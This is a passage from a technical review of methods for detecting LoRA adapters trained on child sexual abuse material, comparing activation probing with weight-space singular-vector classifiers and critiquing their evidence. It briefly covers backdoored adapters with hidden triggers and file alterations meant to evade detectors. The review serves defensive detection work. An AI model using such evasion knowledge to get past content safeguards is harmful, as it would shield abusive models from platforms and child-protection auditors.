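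2. Load the adapter onto its base model and run the model on the probe, without writing a prompt for it.
3. At each of 30 denoising steps, record the activations at a few chosen layers.
4. Average the activations over the steps and over all the probes, which leaves one list of numbers per layer.
5. Give the lists to a simple linear classifier, trained on lists from labelled adapters.

Let $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_m$ be the probes, $T$ the number of steps, and $h_t$ the activations at a chosen layer at step $t$. For an adapter $\Delta$ on a base model with weights $\theta$, the result of step 4 is

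$$\hat\Psi_m(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t(\theta + \Delta;\, \nu_i)$$

Computing this list is the step that the formal audit problem calls $\Phi$.

Suriyakumar and colleagues fixed the random seed so that every adapter received the same noise. The choice of noise does not seem to matter much. When they averaged different subsets of the probes, a classifier could not tell the averages apart.

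They also prove that the average converges as the number of probes grows, and that a suitable classifier will then label adapters correctly. But the proof assumes that the averages for harmful and harmless adapters are clearly separate, which only experiments can show.

The compute needed for an audit depends on the number of probes. With 1,024 probes and 30 steps, the auditor runs the denoising network up to 30,720 times per adapter. Making one picture in 50 steps, with two noise estimates per step, takes 100 runs, so the full audit uses about as much compute as making 300 pictures. An audit with four probes uses about as much as making one picture.

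Suriyakumar told Zewe that the team never prompts the model or runs it to the end. However, the paper describes a deterministic solver, which updates the latent from each step to the next. If the latents pass through 30 such updates, the final latents will have lost most of their noise. The decoder never runs, but the legal status of an undecoded latent is unsettled. An auditor might reduce the legal risk by recording only the early steps, though the published results use all 30.

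### Where to record

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and then expands it. Skip connections carry detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half, bypassing the narrow middle. According to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), the activations in the middle determine most of a picture's high-level content, and adding the right vector to them can make a generated face smile. *CASL* (2026), a method for interpreting and editing diffusion models, uses the same layer because skip connections do not directly affect it.

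Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore started with the middle layer, but it was not enough. On adapters from CivitAI, the best single layer for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL was in the shrinking half of the U-Net, at a point where the network takes in the prompt. Combining several layers worked better than using any one of them, and the method of combining them made little difference. FLUX has no U-Net, so they recorded activations from one layer in each third of its transformer, for both the text and the image inputs.

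An auditor might hope to do better by designing the probes instead of drawing them at random. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) studies learned probes, which are inputs that a program adjusts until a network's responses to them are as informative as possible about, for instance, the network's training data.

Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against searching for the inputs that best distinguish CSAM adapters. The adapters may generate CSAM from those same inputs, so a deliberate search for them might count as intent to generate it. Nobody knows how much this decision reduces accuracy. The reduction may be small, because learned probes can overfit, and the researchers had as few as 18 CSAM adapters for one base model.

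### Why an adapter shifts the activations

It may seem odd that random noise and no prompt could reveal what an adapter has learned. The explanation is that an adapter changes the weights the network uses for every input, and the effects add up. These invented numbers show one activation for four probes, before and after loading an adapter:

| Probe | Base model | With adapter | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
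| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The activation varies far more between probes than it does between the two models, but the adapter always pushes it the same way. For a small change to the weights, one can approximate the push with a linear formula:

$$h_t(\theta + \Delta;\, \nu) \approx h_t(\theta;\, \nu) + J_t(\nu)\,\Delta$$

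The matrix $J_t(\nu)$ records how much each activation moves when each weight changes slightly. Averaging over steps and probes gives

$$\hat\Psi_m(\Delta) \approx \hat\Psi_m(0) + \bar J\,\Delta$$

Neither $\hat\Psi_m(0)$ nor $\bar J$ depends on the adapter. So if two people train adapters on similar pictures, and training changes the weights in similar directions, the activations will also shift in similar directions. A linear classifier can test for that direction. It does not need the base model's activations, because subtracting them would shift every adapter's activations by the same amount.

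The formula also shows two limitations. Doubling $\Delta$ doubles the shift, so the activations depend on the size of an adapter's changes as well as on what it learned. And $\bar J$ reduces millions of weights to far fewer numbers, so two quite different adapters could produce nearly the same shift. The approximation is also less accurate for adapters that change the model a lot.

Researchers have found a similar effect in language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using the first few words of unrelated web text. The average difference in activations was enough to identify the subject. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over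 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting to data that all share one theme. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data were more varied. If image adapters behave the same way, Gaussian probing should work best on adapters trained on a single narrow subject, and its results on those may overstate how well it works on adapters trained on mixed collections.

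### A controlled test on adult images

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on a lawful target. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult sexual images, across three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev. They used Thorn's detection software to find and remove any adult images flagged as possible CSAM.

Each adapter had randomly chosen training settings, including the rank, the learning rate and which parts of the model to change. The number of training images ranged from 1 to 1,000, as did the number of training steps. Randomizing the settings prevented a classifier from succeeding just because, for example, the adapters trained on adult content had a higher rank.

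The researchers compared Gaussian probing with a classifier that takes the weights as input, a baseline they call "raw weights". A LoRA adapter has too many weights to use in full, so they multiplied each layer's weights by a random matrix to get a shorter list.

Both methods were almost perfect when the training and test adapters came from the same datasets. Suriyakumar and colleagues regard this as an upper limit on performance, because uploads on a real site vary in many ways that they had controlled. In a harder test, they left one ordinary dataset and one adult dataset out of training, then tested the classifier on adapters made from those two. Both methods still did well, with raw weights better for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and Gaussian probing better for SDXL.

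Suriyakumar and colleagues plan to delete the adult images and the adapters trained on them, partly because some of the images might have been shared without consent. Other groups will therefore find it hard to repeat the study exactly.

### Adapters that change only the text encoder

In the controlled study, some adapters changed the text encoder but not the denoising network. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes of the denoising network missed these adapters entirely. Recording activations from both parts raised AUROC by 0.067 and recall by 28 percentage points over the better of the two alone. The gains for SDXL and FLUX were smaller.

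A platform can prevent this kind of miss fairly easily. An adapter's file usually shows which parts of the model it changes, so the platform can choose where to record activations. But for their later test on CSAM adapters, Suriyakumar and colleagues list only layers in the denoising network, so that test gives little evidence about CSAM adapters that change only the text encoder.

### Content or dataset?

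In the harder test, the classifier trained on raw weights did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models. Suriyakumar and colleagues still trust it less, because they suspect it relies on traces of where the training images came from instead of what the images show.

Dataset bias is an old problem in image recognition. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, mixed photographs from three large web collections and trained a network to identify which collection each came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters was right 72.4% of the time.

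Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that twenty human experts averaged only 45.4% on the same task. A tiny network is unlikely to understand the photographs better than people do. They found that the collections differ in typical resolution, and that resizing the photographs to a common size leaves faint traces of the original resolution. A network could exploit these traces even in computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the photographs by what they show, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance.

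An adapter learns to imitate its training images, so it may pick up such traces along with the subject. If all the adult images came from websites that compress pictures heavily, a classifier could do well by detecting compression.

To check for this, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of two datasets an adapter was trained on. If a method responds only to the difference between ordinary and adult content, it should succeed when one dataset is ordinary and the other is adult, but fail when both are the same type. If it responds to dataset identity, it should succeed on any pair.

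| Base model | Better on held-out datasets | What Gaussian probing responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Raw weights | Mainly content |
| SDXL 1.0 | Gaussian probing | Content and dataset identity |
| FLUX.1-dev | Raw weights | Mainly content |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing was close to chance at distinguishing two datasets of the same kind, but did well when the datasets were of different kinds. Raw weights could separate the datasets in both cases. On SDXL, Gaussian probing seemed to use both the kind of dataset and its identity. SDXL was also the only base model on which Gaussian probing beat raw weights in the harder test, which is some evidence against the claim that dataset identity is a distraction.

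Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that an offender could easily alter superficial traces but could not alter the content signal without changing what the adapter does. This is a good reason to prefer a method that relies on content, but it is less clear that the pairwise test identifies one. The test shows what information the weights contain, which may not be the information the adult-content classifier used. The raw-weights classifier did well on datasets it had never seen, which it should not have done if it had only memorised particular datasets. It may have used real differences in content or traces that adult datasets share, and neither experiment shows which.

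Near-guessing on two ordinary datasets could also be a weakness. If one contains paintings and the other street scenes, a method that responds to content ought to notice. Fortunately, there is separate evidence that Gaussian probing can detect finer differences. Africa and colleagues tried it on harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,024 probes and an empty prompt:

| What the classifier had to distinguish | Source of the training images | AUROC |
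|---|---|---|
| Seven subjects, such as birds, scenes and textures | A different dataset for each subject | 0.986 |
| Faces of children, youths and adults | One dataset of synthetic faces | 0.967 |
| Genera of animals | One dataset of wildlife photographs | 0.860 |

The highest score is the least informative, because each subject came from its own dataset and the classifier could have used dataset identity. The faces all came from one dataset, so a score of 0.967 is much better evidence that the activations reflect what the pictures show. (Africa and colleagues' own method, which reads the weights, scored higher on both faces and genera.)

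### A shortcut on CivitAI

In the controlled study, training settings had nothing to do with content. On a real site they do. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected SDXL adapters from CivitAI and compared the settings in their metadata:

| Median setting | Ordinary adapters | Adult adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 32 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Training steps | 1,616 | 1,776 |
| Training images | 360 | 590 |

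These differences suggest that makers of adult adapters tend to change the base model more. A classifier could therefore do well by measuring the size of the change and ignoring its content.

The paper reports a total of 1,118 adapters, but its counts of 493 ordinary and 525 adult adapters add up to 1,018. Its table of settings includes values for as many as 508 ordinary and 547 adult adapters, more than the stated number in each class. The discrepancy is probably a clerical error, and it is too small to explain the main result.

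The labels are also less certain than in the controlled study. Only the makers of these adapters know what they were trained on, so the researchers labeled them using metadata, sample images and user reports. Some adapters with harmless-looking pages may be adult ones.

At first the two methods did equally well, with an AUROC of 0.920 for raw weights and 0.924 for Gaussian probing. The researchers then trained another classifier on nothing but the size of the change in each layer. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix:

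$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_{ij})^2}$$

This classifier did about as well as the one using raw weights, which suggests that the raw-weights classifier had mostly learned to measure size.

To test their classifiers without information about size, Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled the test adapters so that every layer's change had a norm of 1. They kept the classifiers they had trained on unmodified adapters.

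| Method | AUROC before rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

Using raw weights also produced many more false positives after rescaling. Gaussian probing performed about the same or slightly better, so it can't have depended much on size. This is useful evidence because the linear formula implies that size affects the activations.

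The size of the drop for raw weights is uncertain, because the published interval after rescaling, 0.832 ± 0.095, extends above the original 0.920. The result also applies to only one way of using the weights. A platform could give every adapter the same norm before training a raw-weights classifier, which would remove this shortcut.

Rescaling only approximately preserves what an adapter does, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe it as doing so without that qualification. Setting every layer's norm to 1 strengthens some layers and weakens others, so a rescaled adapter may produce somewhat different pictures. The test is a good check for a shortcut but a less realistic model of an offender, because an offender would want the adapter to keep working well. It also covers only one manipulation, and the researchers call for work on others. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report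 it privately so they can fix it before publication.

### The test on real CSAM adapters

For the final test, Suriyakumar and colleagues used 126 CSAM adapters that stayed with authorised organisations. The researchers never saw any CSAM. They do not disclose how the organisations obtained and verified the adapters, to avoid helping anyone find them. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking how anyone established that $y = 1$ for these adapters.

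The harmless examples were around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI. The classifier sorted each adapter into one of three classes: ordinary, adult or CSAM. It put every CSAM adapter in the right class:

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Probes per adapter | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 512 | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 512 | Under 1% |
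| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4 | 4.21% |

Raw weights did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.87 in comparisons involving CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Raw weights give a classifier hundreds of numbers for every layer, and with only 18 positive examples it can easily find coincidental patterns.

The classifier also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these flags may be correct, since an uploader could have included CSAM in an adult training set, and they recommend following up on the flagged adapters. Until someone does, it is safer to count the flags as errors.

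On FLUX, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.21% of ordinary adapters but only 1.90% of adult ones, although Suriyakumar and colleagues expected adult adapters to be the hardest to separate from CSAM adapters. This could be chance, or a result of using only four probes. It could also mean that the classifier was responding to something other than sexual content.

### How much perfect recall proves

A detector can find all 18 adapters in a test and still miss some in use. If its true recall is $r$ and the cases are independent, the chance of detecting all $n$ is $r^n$. The lowest recall that would give a perfect result at least 5% of the time is

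$$r = 0.05^{1/n}$$

The one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 85% for the 18 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters, 92% for the 34 SDXL adapters and 96% for the 74 FLUX adapters. So for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test is compatible with a detector that misses about one CSAM adapter in seven.

Those bounds are too high if the adapters are not independent. One offender may make several adapters from overlapping images with the same settings, and if the classifier detects one of them, it will probably detect the rest. If the 18 adapters came from only six makers, and each maker's adapters were always either all detected or all missed, the bound would fall to about 61%. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the adapters are related in any such way.

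The researchers split the adapters at random into training and test sets, which could have caused another problem. If adapters by the same maker ended up in both sets, the classifier could have recognised the maker's habits instead of the content.

The larger worry is that every CSAM adapter came through authorised organisations and every harmless one came from CivitAI, so the probe may have detected an adapter's source instead of its content. Adult and ordinary adapters differ in their training settings even on the same site, and adapters from different communities could differ more. The researchers' pairwise test for ruling out dataset identity could not be used here, because it needs at least two datasets of each kind and there was only one source of CSAM adapters. Gaussian probing resisted one shortcut in the rescaling test, which makes it more likely that it detected content here too,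 but that test used adult adapters for SDXL and cannot show whether the same holds for CSAM.

Hardware differences could also matter. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that rounding makes activations vary slightly between machines, which they consider harmless because it affects every class alike. It would no longer affect every class alike if the organisations ran the CSAM adapters on one set of machines and the researchers ran the rest on another.

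Press accounts mention none of these limits. Zewe's article for MIT News reports that the procedure identified CSAM adapters with "100 percent accuracy", and Electronics For You's *Researchers develop safer method for detecting harmful AI adaptations* repeats the figure. Neither article gives the number of adapters tested. The 100% figure is the classifier's recall. Its accuracy was lower because it misclassified some harmless adapters for every base model.

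In the paper, Suriyakumar and colleagues more cautiously present the result as evidence that the method can separate these particular groups of adapters, and say that it does not show near-perfect detection in real use. According to Zewe, they plan to test the method on a larger set of models. The most informative addition would be CSAM adapters from makers and communities that the classifier has never seen. An authorised organisation that knows where its adapters came from could run a version of that test now by leaving out all of one maker's adapters during training and checking whether the classifier still detects them.

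## Evidence from the weights alone

An auditor can also examine an adapter's weights without running the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a raw-weights classifier of this kind for comparison, and it seemed to depend partly on how much an adapter changed the model and which dataset it came from. Africa and colleagues try to avoid both shortcuts by taking a single direction from each matrix, the main one that the adapter adds to a layer's output.

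The detector needs no prompts and produces no images or latents, so the unsettled legal status of latents doesn't matter. The auditor must still possess the adapter, however. The researchers trained and tested the detector only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of faces as their closest lawful proxy for CSAM.

Other researchers had already shown that an adapter's weights reveal a good deal about its training data. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, trained 30 adapters on each of 140 artists, flattened each adapter's matrices into one list of numbers and compressed the lists. Grouping new adapters by these lists matched the true artists with a score of 0.965, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.890 for the best method based on the training images. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for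 Diffusion Models*, made 100,000 adapters of everyday subjects and 160 for a small test on harmful content. Their classifier distinguished adapters trained on explicit anime images from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but the test set had only 32 adapters, and the figure is for the best-performing layer. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, studied language models with hidden triggers. They correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three model families, using 20 statistics per adapter. The attacks used only two triggers, both of which also appeared in the training examples, and were not designed to evade detection.

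Flattened weights work less well when adapters come from many makers. Adapters of different ranks flatten into lists of different lengths, so Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) pad the shorter lists in *Adapters as Data*. Two adapters can also have different weights but change the model in exactly the same way, because many pairs of matrices $B$ and $A$ have the same product. When Africa and colleagues applied the method of Liu and colleagues to rank-16 adapters with varied training settings, it identified the subject with an AUROC of only 0.673.

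### The leading direction

An adapter adds the matrix $\Delta W = BA$ to a layer's weights, so an input vector $x$ produces the extra output $\Delta W x$. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1 in the input, each $u$ is a direction of length 1 in the output, and each $\sigma$ is a strength. The $u$'s are at right angles to one another, as are the $v$'s, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. For each piece, the layer takes the component of the input along $v$, multiplies it by $\sigma$, and adds that much of $u$ to the output. Africa and colleagues keep only $u_1$, the leading left singular vector.

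They justify this choice with an idealised adapter that has learned one subject:

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w a^T, \qquad \Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^T x)\,w$$

The vector $a$ is a cue, $w$ is what the adapter adds when the cue is present, and $\gamma$ is the strength of that addition. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector uses the cross-attention value matrices, which take the vectors for the words in the prompt as input. In the painted-teapot adapter, $a$ would match the vector for "vorpik", and $w$ would push the image towards the teapot.

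Take $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $a = (2, 0)$ and $\gamma = 5$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ matches the cue and gives the output $(6, 8)$, which is ten times $w$. The input $(0, 1)$ gives zero. The decomposition has a single piece, with $\sigma_1 = 10$, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the leading left direction is exactly $w$. Here is what happens when one part of the adapter changes:

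| Version | First row | Second row | Leading left direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (6, 0) | (8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Half the strength | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Cue changed to (0, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Subject changed to (0.8, 0.6) | (8, 0) | (6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Only a change of subject alters the direction. An uploader who picks a different trigger changes $a$, and one who rescales the adapter changes $\gamma$, but neither change affects $u_1$. (Flipping the signs of both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves the matrix the same, so the software also has to choose signs consistently.)

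The way LoRA adapters are initialised is another reason to prefer the output side. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random. In the idealised case, the first step changes $B$ along $w$, while the random matrix $A$ distorts the cue. The output direction is therefore cleaner than the input direction, at least early in training.

The left vectors also identified an adapter's subject better in experiments. Classifying adapters into seven subjects by their leading right vectors, $v_1$, gave an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.979 for the left vectors. Using both was no better than using the left vectors alone. Qiu and colleagues do use the right vectors, because they want to find a prompt that reveals the concept. Their method then generates images from the most promising prompts, so it cannot be used for CSAM.

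### Where real adapters differ from the ideal

An adapter of rank 16 can have up to 16 pieces in each matrix, and training on varied photographs adds changes that have little to do with the subject. Africa and colleagues use a standard result, Wedin's theorem, to limit how far these extra changes can turn the leading direction. If the gap between the two largest singular values is $g$, and the extra change has a largest singular value $\varepsilon$ smaller than $g$, then the angle between the old and new directions satisfies

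$$\sin(\text{angle}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{g - \varepsilon}$$

Suppose the two largest singular values are 10 and 4, and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The gap is 6, so the sine is at most 0.2 and the direction turns by no more than about 12 degrees. If the second singular value were 9 instead, the gap would be 1 and the theorem would give no bound on how far the direction turns.

The gap may well be small in an adapter that has learned several things with roughly equal strength. The leading direction could then match any one of them or a blend. Using the top few directions helps if they still include the subject, but that group can also be unstable.

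The mathematics shows that $u_1$ should be close to whatever the adapter adds. The detector also depends on the assumption that two people who train on different photographs of the same subject will add similar things, and only experiments can establish whether that is true.

### The benchmark

Africa and colleagues trained about 4,730 adapters in total. The main benchmark contains 957 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a single concept with its own selection of images. They randomised the rank (8, 16 or 32), the learning rate and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training).

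For each adapter, they computed $u_1$ for 16 value matrices and joined the results into a list of 12,480 numbers, a length that doesn't depend on the adapter's rank. They then trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on four-fifths of the adapters and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every adapter had been tested.

| Subject | Adapters | AUROC against all the others |
|---|---|---|
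| Faces | 300 | 0.998 |
| Genera of animals | 300 | 0.984 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |
| Average | | 0.976 |

The average is very high, though the perfect score for land cover comes from only ten adapters. The classifier was worse at naming the subject than at ranking adapters. It named the right category 76% of the time, averaged over the seven categories, and often confused natural images such as birds, scenes and textures.

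The AUROC fell to about chance in two negative controls, to 0.500 when the researchers shuffled the labels and to 0.506 when they replaced the weights with random numbers. They also tried to predict the training settings from $u_1$, and scored 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for the optimiser. These low scores are encouraging because adult and ordinary adapters on CivitAI differ in their settings, which a classifier could have used to tell them apart.

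The caption is another possible shortcut. Duszenko and Bielak put the class name in every training caption and found that cross-attention layers, which process the text, revealed the most about the class. Liu and colleagues gave each adapter a random token instead of a style name and found that cross-attention revealed the least about style. Some of Duszenko and Bielak's success may therefore have come from the class name in the captions rather than the pictures. Africa and colleagues checked for this by randomising captions, and the AUROC was 1.00, compared with 0.99 for adapters with real captions.

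Dataset bias was harder to rule out because each of the seven subjects came from its own dataset. Only birds also appeared in the dataset of animal genera. The researchers trained a bird detector on one source and tested it on birds from the other. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training set included both sources.

They conclude that $u_1$ reflects the subject and not just the dataset. The scores are well above guessing, so the subject matters, but the drop suggests that the dataset probably also contributed to the original result. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because one of the two sources contained only woodpeckers.

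The age test avoids this problem, since all 300 adapters learned synthetic faces from one dataset. Distinguishing children, youths and adults gave an AUROC of 0.993. The method also worked on newer base models, with a separate classifier for each:

| Base model | Seven subjects | Age | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| SDXL | 0.997 | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.998 |

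The FLUX age score comes from 150 adapters, half as many as for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Direction and size

To find out which property of the weights carries the information, Africa and colleagues gave the classifier different summaries of the same matrices. (The score for $u_1$ is slightly different here because it comes from a separate run.)

| Summary of each matrix | Numbers per adapter | AUROC for seven subjects |
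|---|---|---|
| Three leading left directions | 37,440 | 0.985 |
| Leading left direction ($u_1$) | 12,480 | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 128 | 0.959 |
| Average of the entries | 12,480 | 0.872 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | 16 | 0.850 |

A single direction does nearly as well as three. The magnitude of the change also helps identify the subject: 128 singular values, which measure only strength, reached 0.959, and the overall size of the changes alone did well above guessing. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that only the direction of the change identifies the subject.

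Size might distinguish these seven subjects because their datasets differ, for example in how varied the images are. Repeating the comparison on the age adapters alone would help to settle this. Whatever the explanation, $u_1$ has the advantage of excluding size.

### Comparison with Gaussian probing

Africa and colleagues ran their own version of Gaussian probing on the same adapters. The seven-subject comparison covers the 860 adapters for which they had both kinds of data:

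| Test | Leading direction | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Age, AUROC | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus, AUROC | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects, AUROC | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| Seven subjects, right category named | 74% | 82% |

The weights were better for fine distinctions within one kind of subject, and the activations were better across the mixed collection. Within that collection, Gaussian probing did better on birds, scenes and textures, while the leading direction did better on faces, genera, objects and land cover. The two methods seem to make partly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone.

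The comparison is probably unfair to Gaussian probing. Africa and colleagues recorded activations only in the middle of the U-Net, which Suriyakumar and colleagues had found was not enough. The leading-direction method also did worst when it used the middle alone, with an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.963 for the shrinking half and 0.959 for the expanding half. Recording activations in more places might narrow the gap on genus and could erase the small gap on age.

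Computing the leading direction $u_1$ takes much less computation than Gaussian probing. Gaussian probing has to run the denoising network many times per adapter, usually on a graphics processor, while $u_1$ requires some linear algebra on the thin matrices $B$ and $A$, which an ordinary processor can do. A site with tens of thousands of adapters to check might therefore compute $u_1$ first.

Gaussian probing has better evidence than $u_1$ for detecting CSAM adapters, because Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it on 126 of them and nobody has reported such a test of $u_1$. They attributed the poor results of raw weights to the small number of examples, which may be less of a problem for $u_1$. Africa and colleagues found that $u_1$ reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with only three training adapters per subject and about 0.97 with 80.

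### Adapters that have nothing to do with age

Most adapters on a public site have nothing to do with children. A classifier trained to choose between "child", "youth" and "adult" has no option for an adapter trained on landscapes, so it might assign one to an age group with high confidence. Africa and colleagues tested for this by running the age classifier on 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover.

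It was close to undecided on nearly all of them. With three classes, the lowest possible value for the highest probability is 0.333, and the average was 0.367. None of the 627 adapters scored above 0.7, the threshold that the researchers chose for a confident answer. By the same calculation as for the CSAM adapters in the previous section, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of confident errors is

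$$1 - 0.05^{1/627} \approx 0.48\%$$

The same test on 627 SDXL adapters also gave no confident errors. These bounds apply to adapters like those tested, and a site's uploads will include many that are harder to classify, especially adapters of people.

Africa and colleagues tested 100 harmless adapters of people, and again none scored above 0.7. They take this as a sign that the classifier responds to age and not to faces in general. However, the classifier may work only on adapters trained on faces from its own dataset. Every face has an apparent age, so if many of these people were recognisably adults, a good age classifier should have classified them as adults with high confidence. A test on faces of known ages from a second dataset would distinguish the two explanations.

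The researchers also tested detection without labelled examples. They left one category out at a time and measured whether its adapters looked unusual compared with the rest. This worked for textures (AUROC 0.96) and scenes (0.92), but the age adapters scored 0.49, no better than guessing. A platform therefore can't find the adapters it cares about by looking for outliers, and has to train a classifier on examples of the relevant property.

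### Mixed training sets

To see what happens when only some of the training images show children, Africa and colleagues trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with 30 adapters at each level from 10% to 90% children. They then applied the age classifier, which had not been trained on any mixed adapters.

The probability that the classifier gave to "child" rose steadily with the share of children, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). The classifier was therefore measuring something that varies smoothly and had not just memorised the pure cases.

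However, the probability crossed the midpoint only when children made up around 55% of the training images. A platform that flagged adapters above the midpoint would miss most of those where the share was a quarter. It could lower the threshold, at the risk of more false flags, or train the classifier on mixtures.

A separate experiment suggests that a classifier can detect smaller shares. The researchers mixed some faces into the training images of otherwise unrelated adapters and tested whether $u_1$ could distinguish the mixed adapters from the pure ones. When faces made up 5% to 10% of the images, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88, and it reached 1.00 at 50%. Detecting that some images show faces is probably easier than detecting that some of the faces are children's, so these figures don't directly apply to a training set that mostly shows adults.

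### Hidden triggers

Changing the trigger should not change $u_1$, so the method should work even when only the adapter's maker knows the trigger. Africa and colleagues trained 60 adapters that learned faces of a particular age only in connection with the phrase "sks person". They included harmless images in the training so that the adapters would behave normally without the trigger. For comparison, they trained 60 matching adapters that learned the faces without a trigger.

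The classifier identified the age group perfectly when the adapters had learned it without a hidden trigger. For the hidden-trigger adapters, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children, 0.68 for youths and, by implication, about 0.85 for adults. Children were the easiest group to recognise, which is good news for child safety.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however many groups there are, so the paper's "0.33 chance floor" is the wrong baseline for these scores. 0.33 is the accuracy expected from guessing among three age groups. The overall score of 0.83 is still clearly better than guessing, but the score for youths is much less impressive than the paper suggests. It is also imprecise. If there were 20 adapters in each age group, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.53 to 0.83.

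Africa and colleagues report the 0.83 within the hidden-trigger group, so the classifier had probably trained on other adapters with the same trigger and construction. A platform would seldom have such examples. The test of 60 adapters also covers only a rare, meaningless trigger, so it can't show whether an ordinary word would behave the same way, as the idealised model predicts.

The classifier could also distinguish hidden-trigger adapters from open ones perfectly, but using it to detect concealment could also flag harmless DreamBooth adapters.

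### Changes to the file

An offender might alter a finished adapter to try to evade a detector. Africa and colleagues made several simple changes to the age adapters and scored the altered adapters with a classifier trained on unaltered ones. Before the changes, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.992.

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the weights by 0.25 or 4 | 0.992 |
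| Giving the changes equal norms | 0.992 |
| Storing each number in 16 or 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Storing each number in 4 bits | 0.990 |
| Adding random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Adding random noise twice as large as the weights | 0.971 |

The first two results follow from the definition, because $u_1$ has length 1 whatever the size of the matrix. The noise results are more informative. Random noise spreads over hundreds of directions, so little of it falls along any one. An adapter with that much noise would probably make poor pictures, so an offender would have little reason to add more.

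None of these changes targets the detector's method. The researchers report that two further evasion techniques were moderately effective, but they withhold the details to avoid helping offenders. They also did not test the method on changes to the text encoder, so their results don't show whether it could detect an adapter that changes only the text encoder.

Outsiders can't tell whether "moderately effective" means a small drop in AUROC or a serious one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues likewise leave open how their detector would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. A high score from the leading-direction detector is therefore more informative than a low one, at least when the maker may have heard of the method. Before relying on low scores, a platform would need to learn the two techniques from the institute in confidence and test its own version of the detector against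 them.

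## Whether results on harmless stand-ins carry over to the real target

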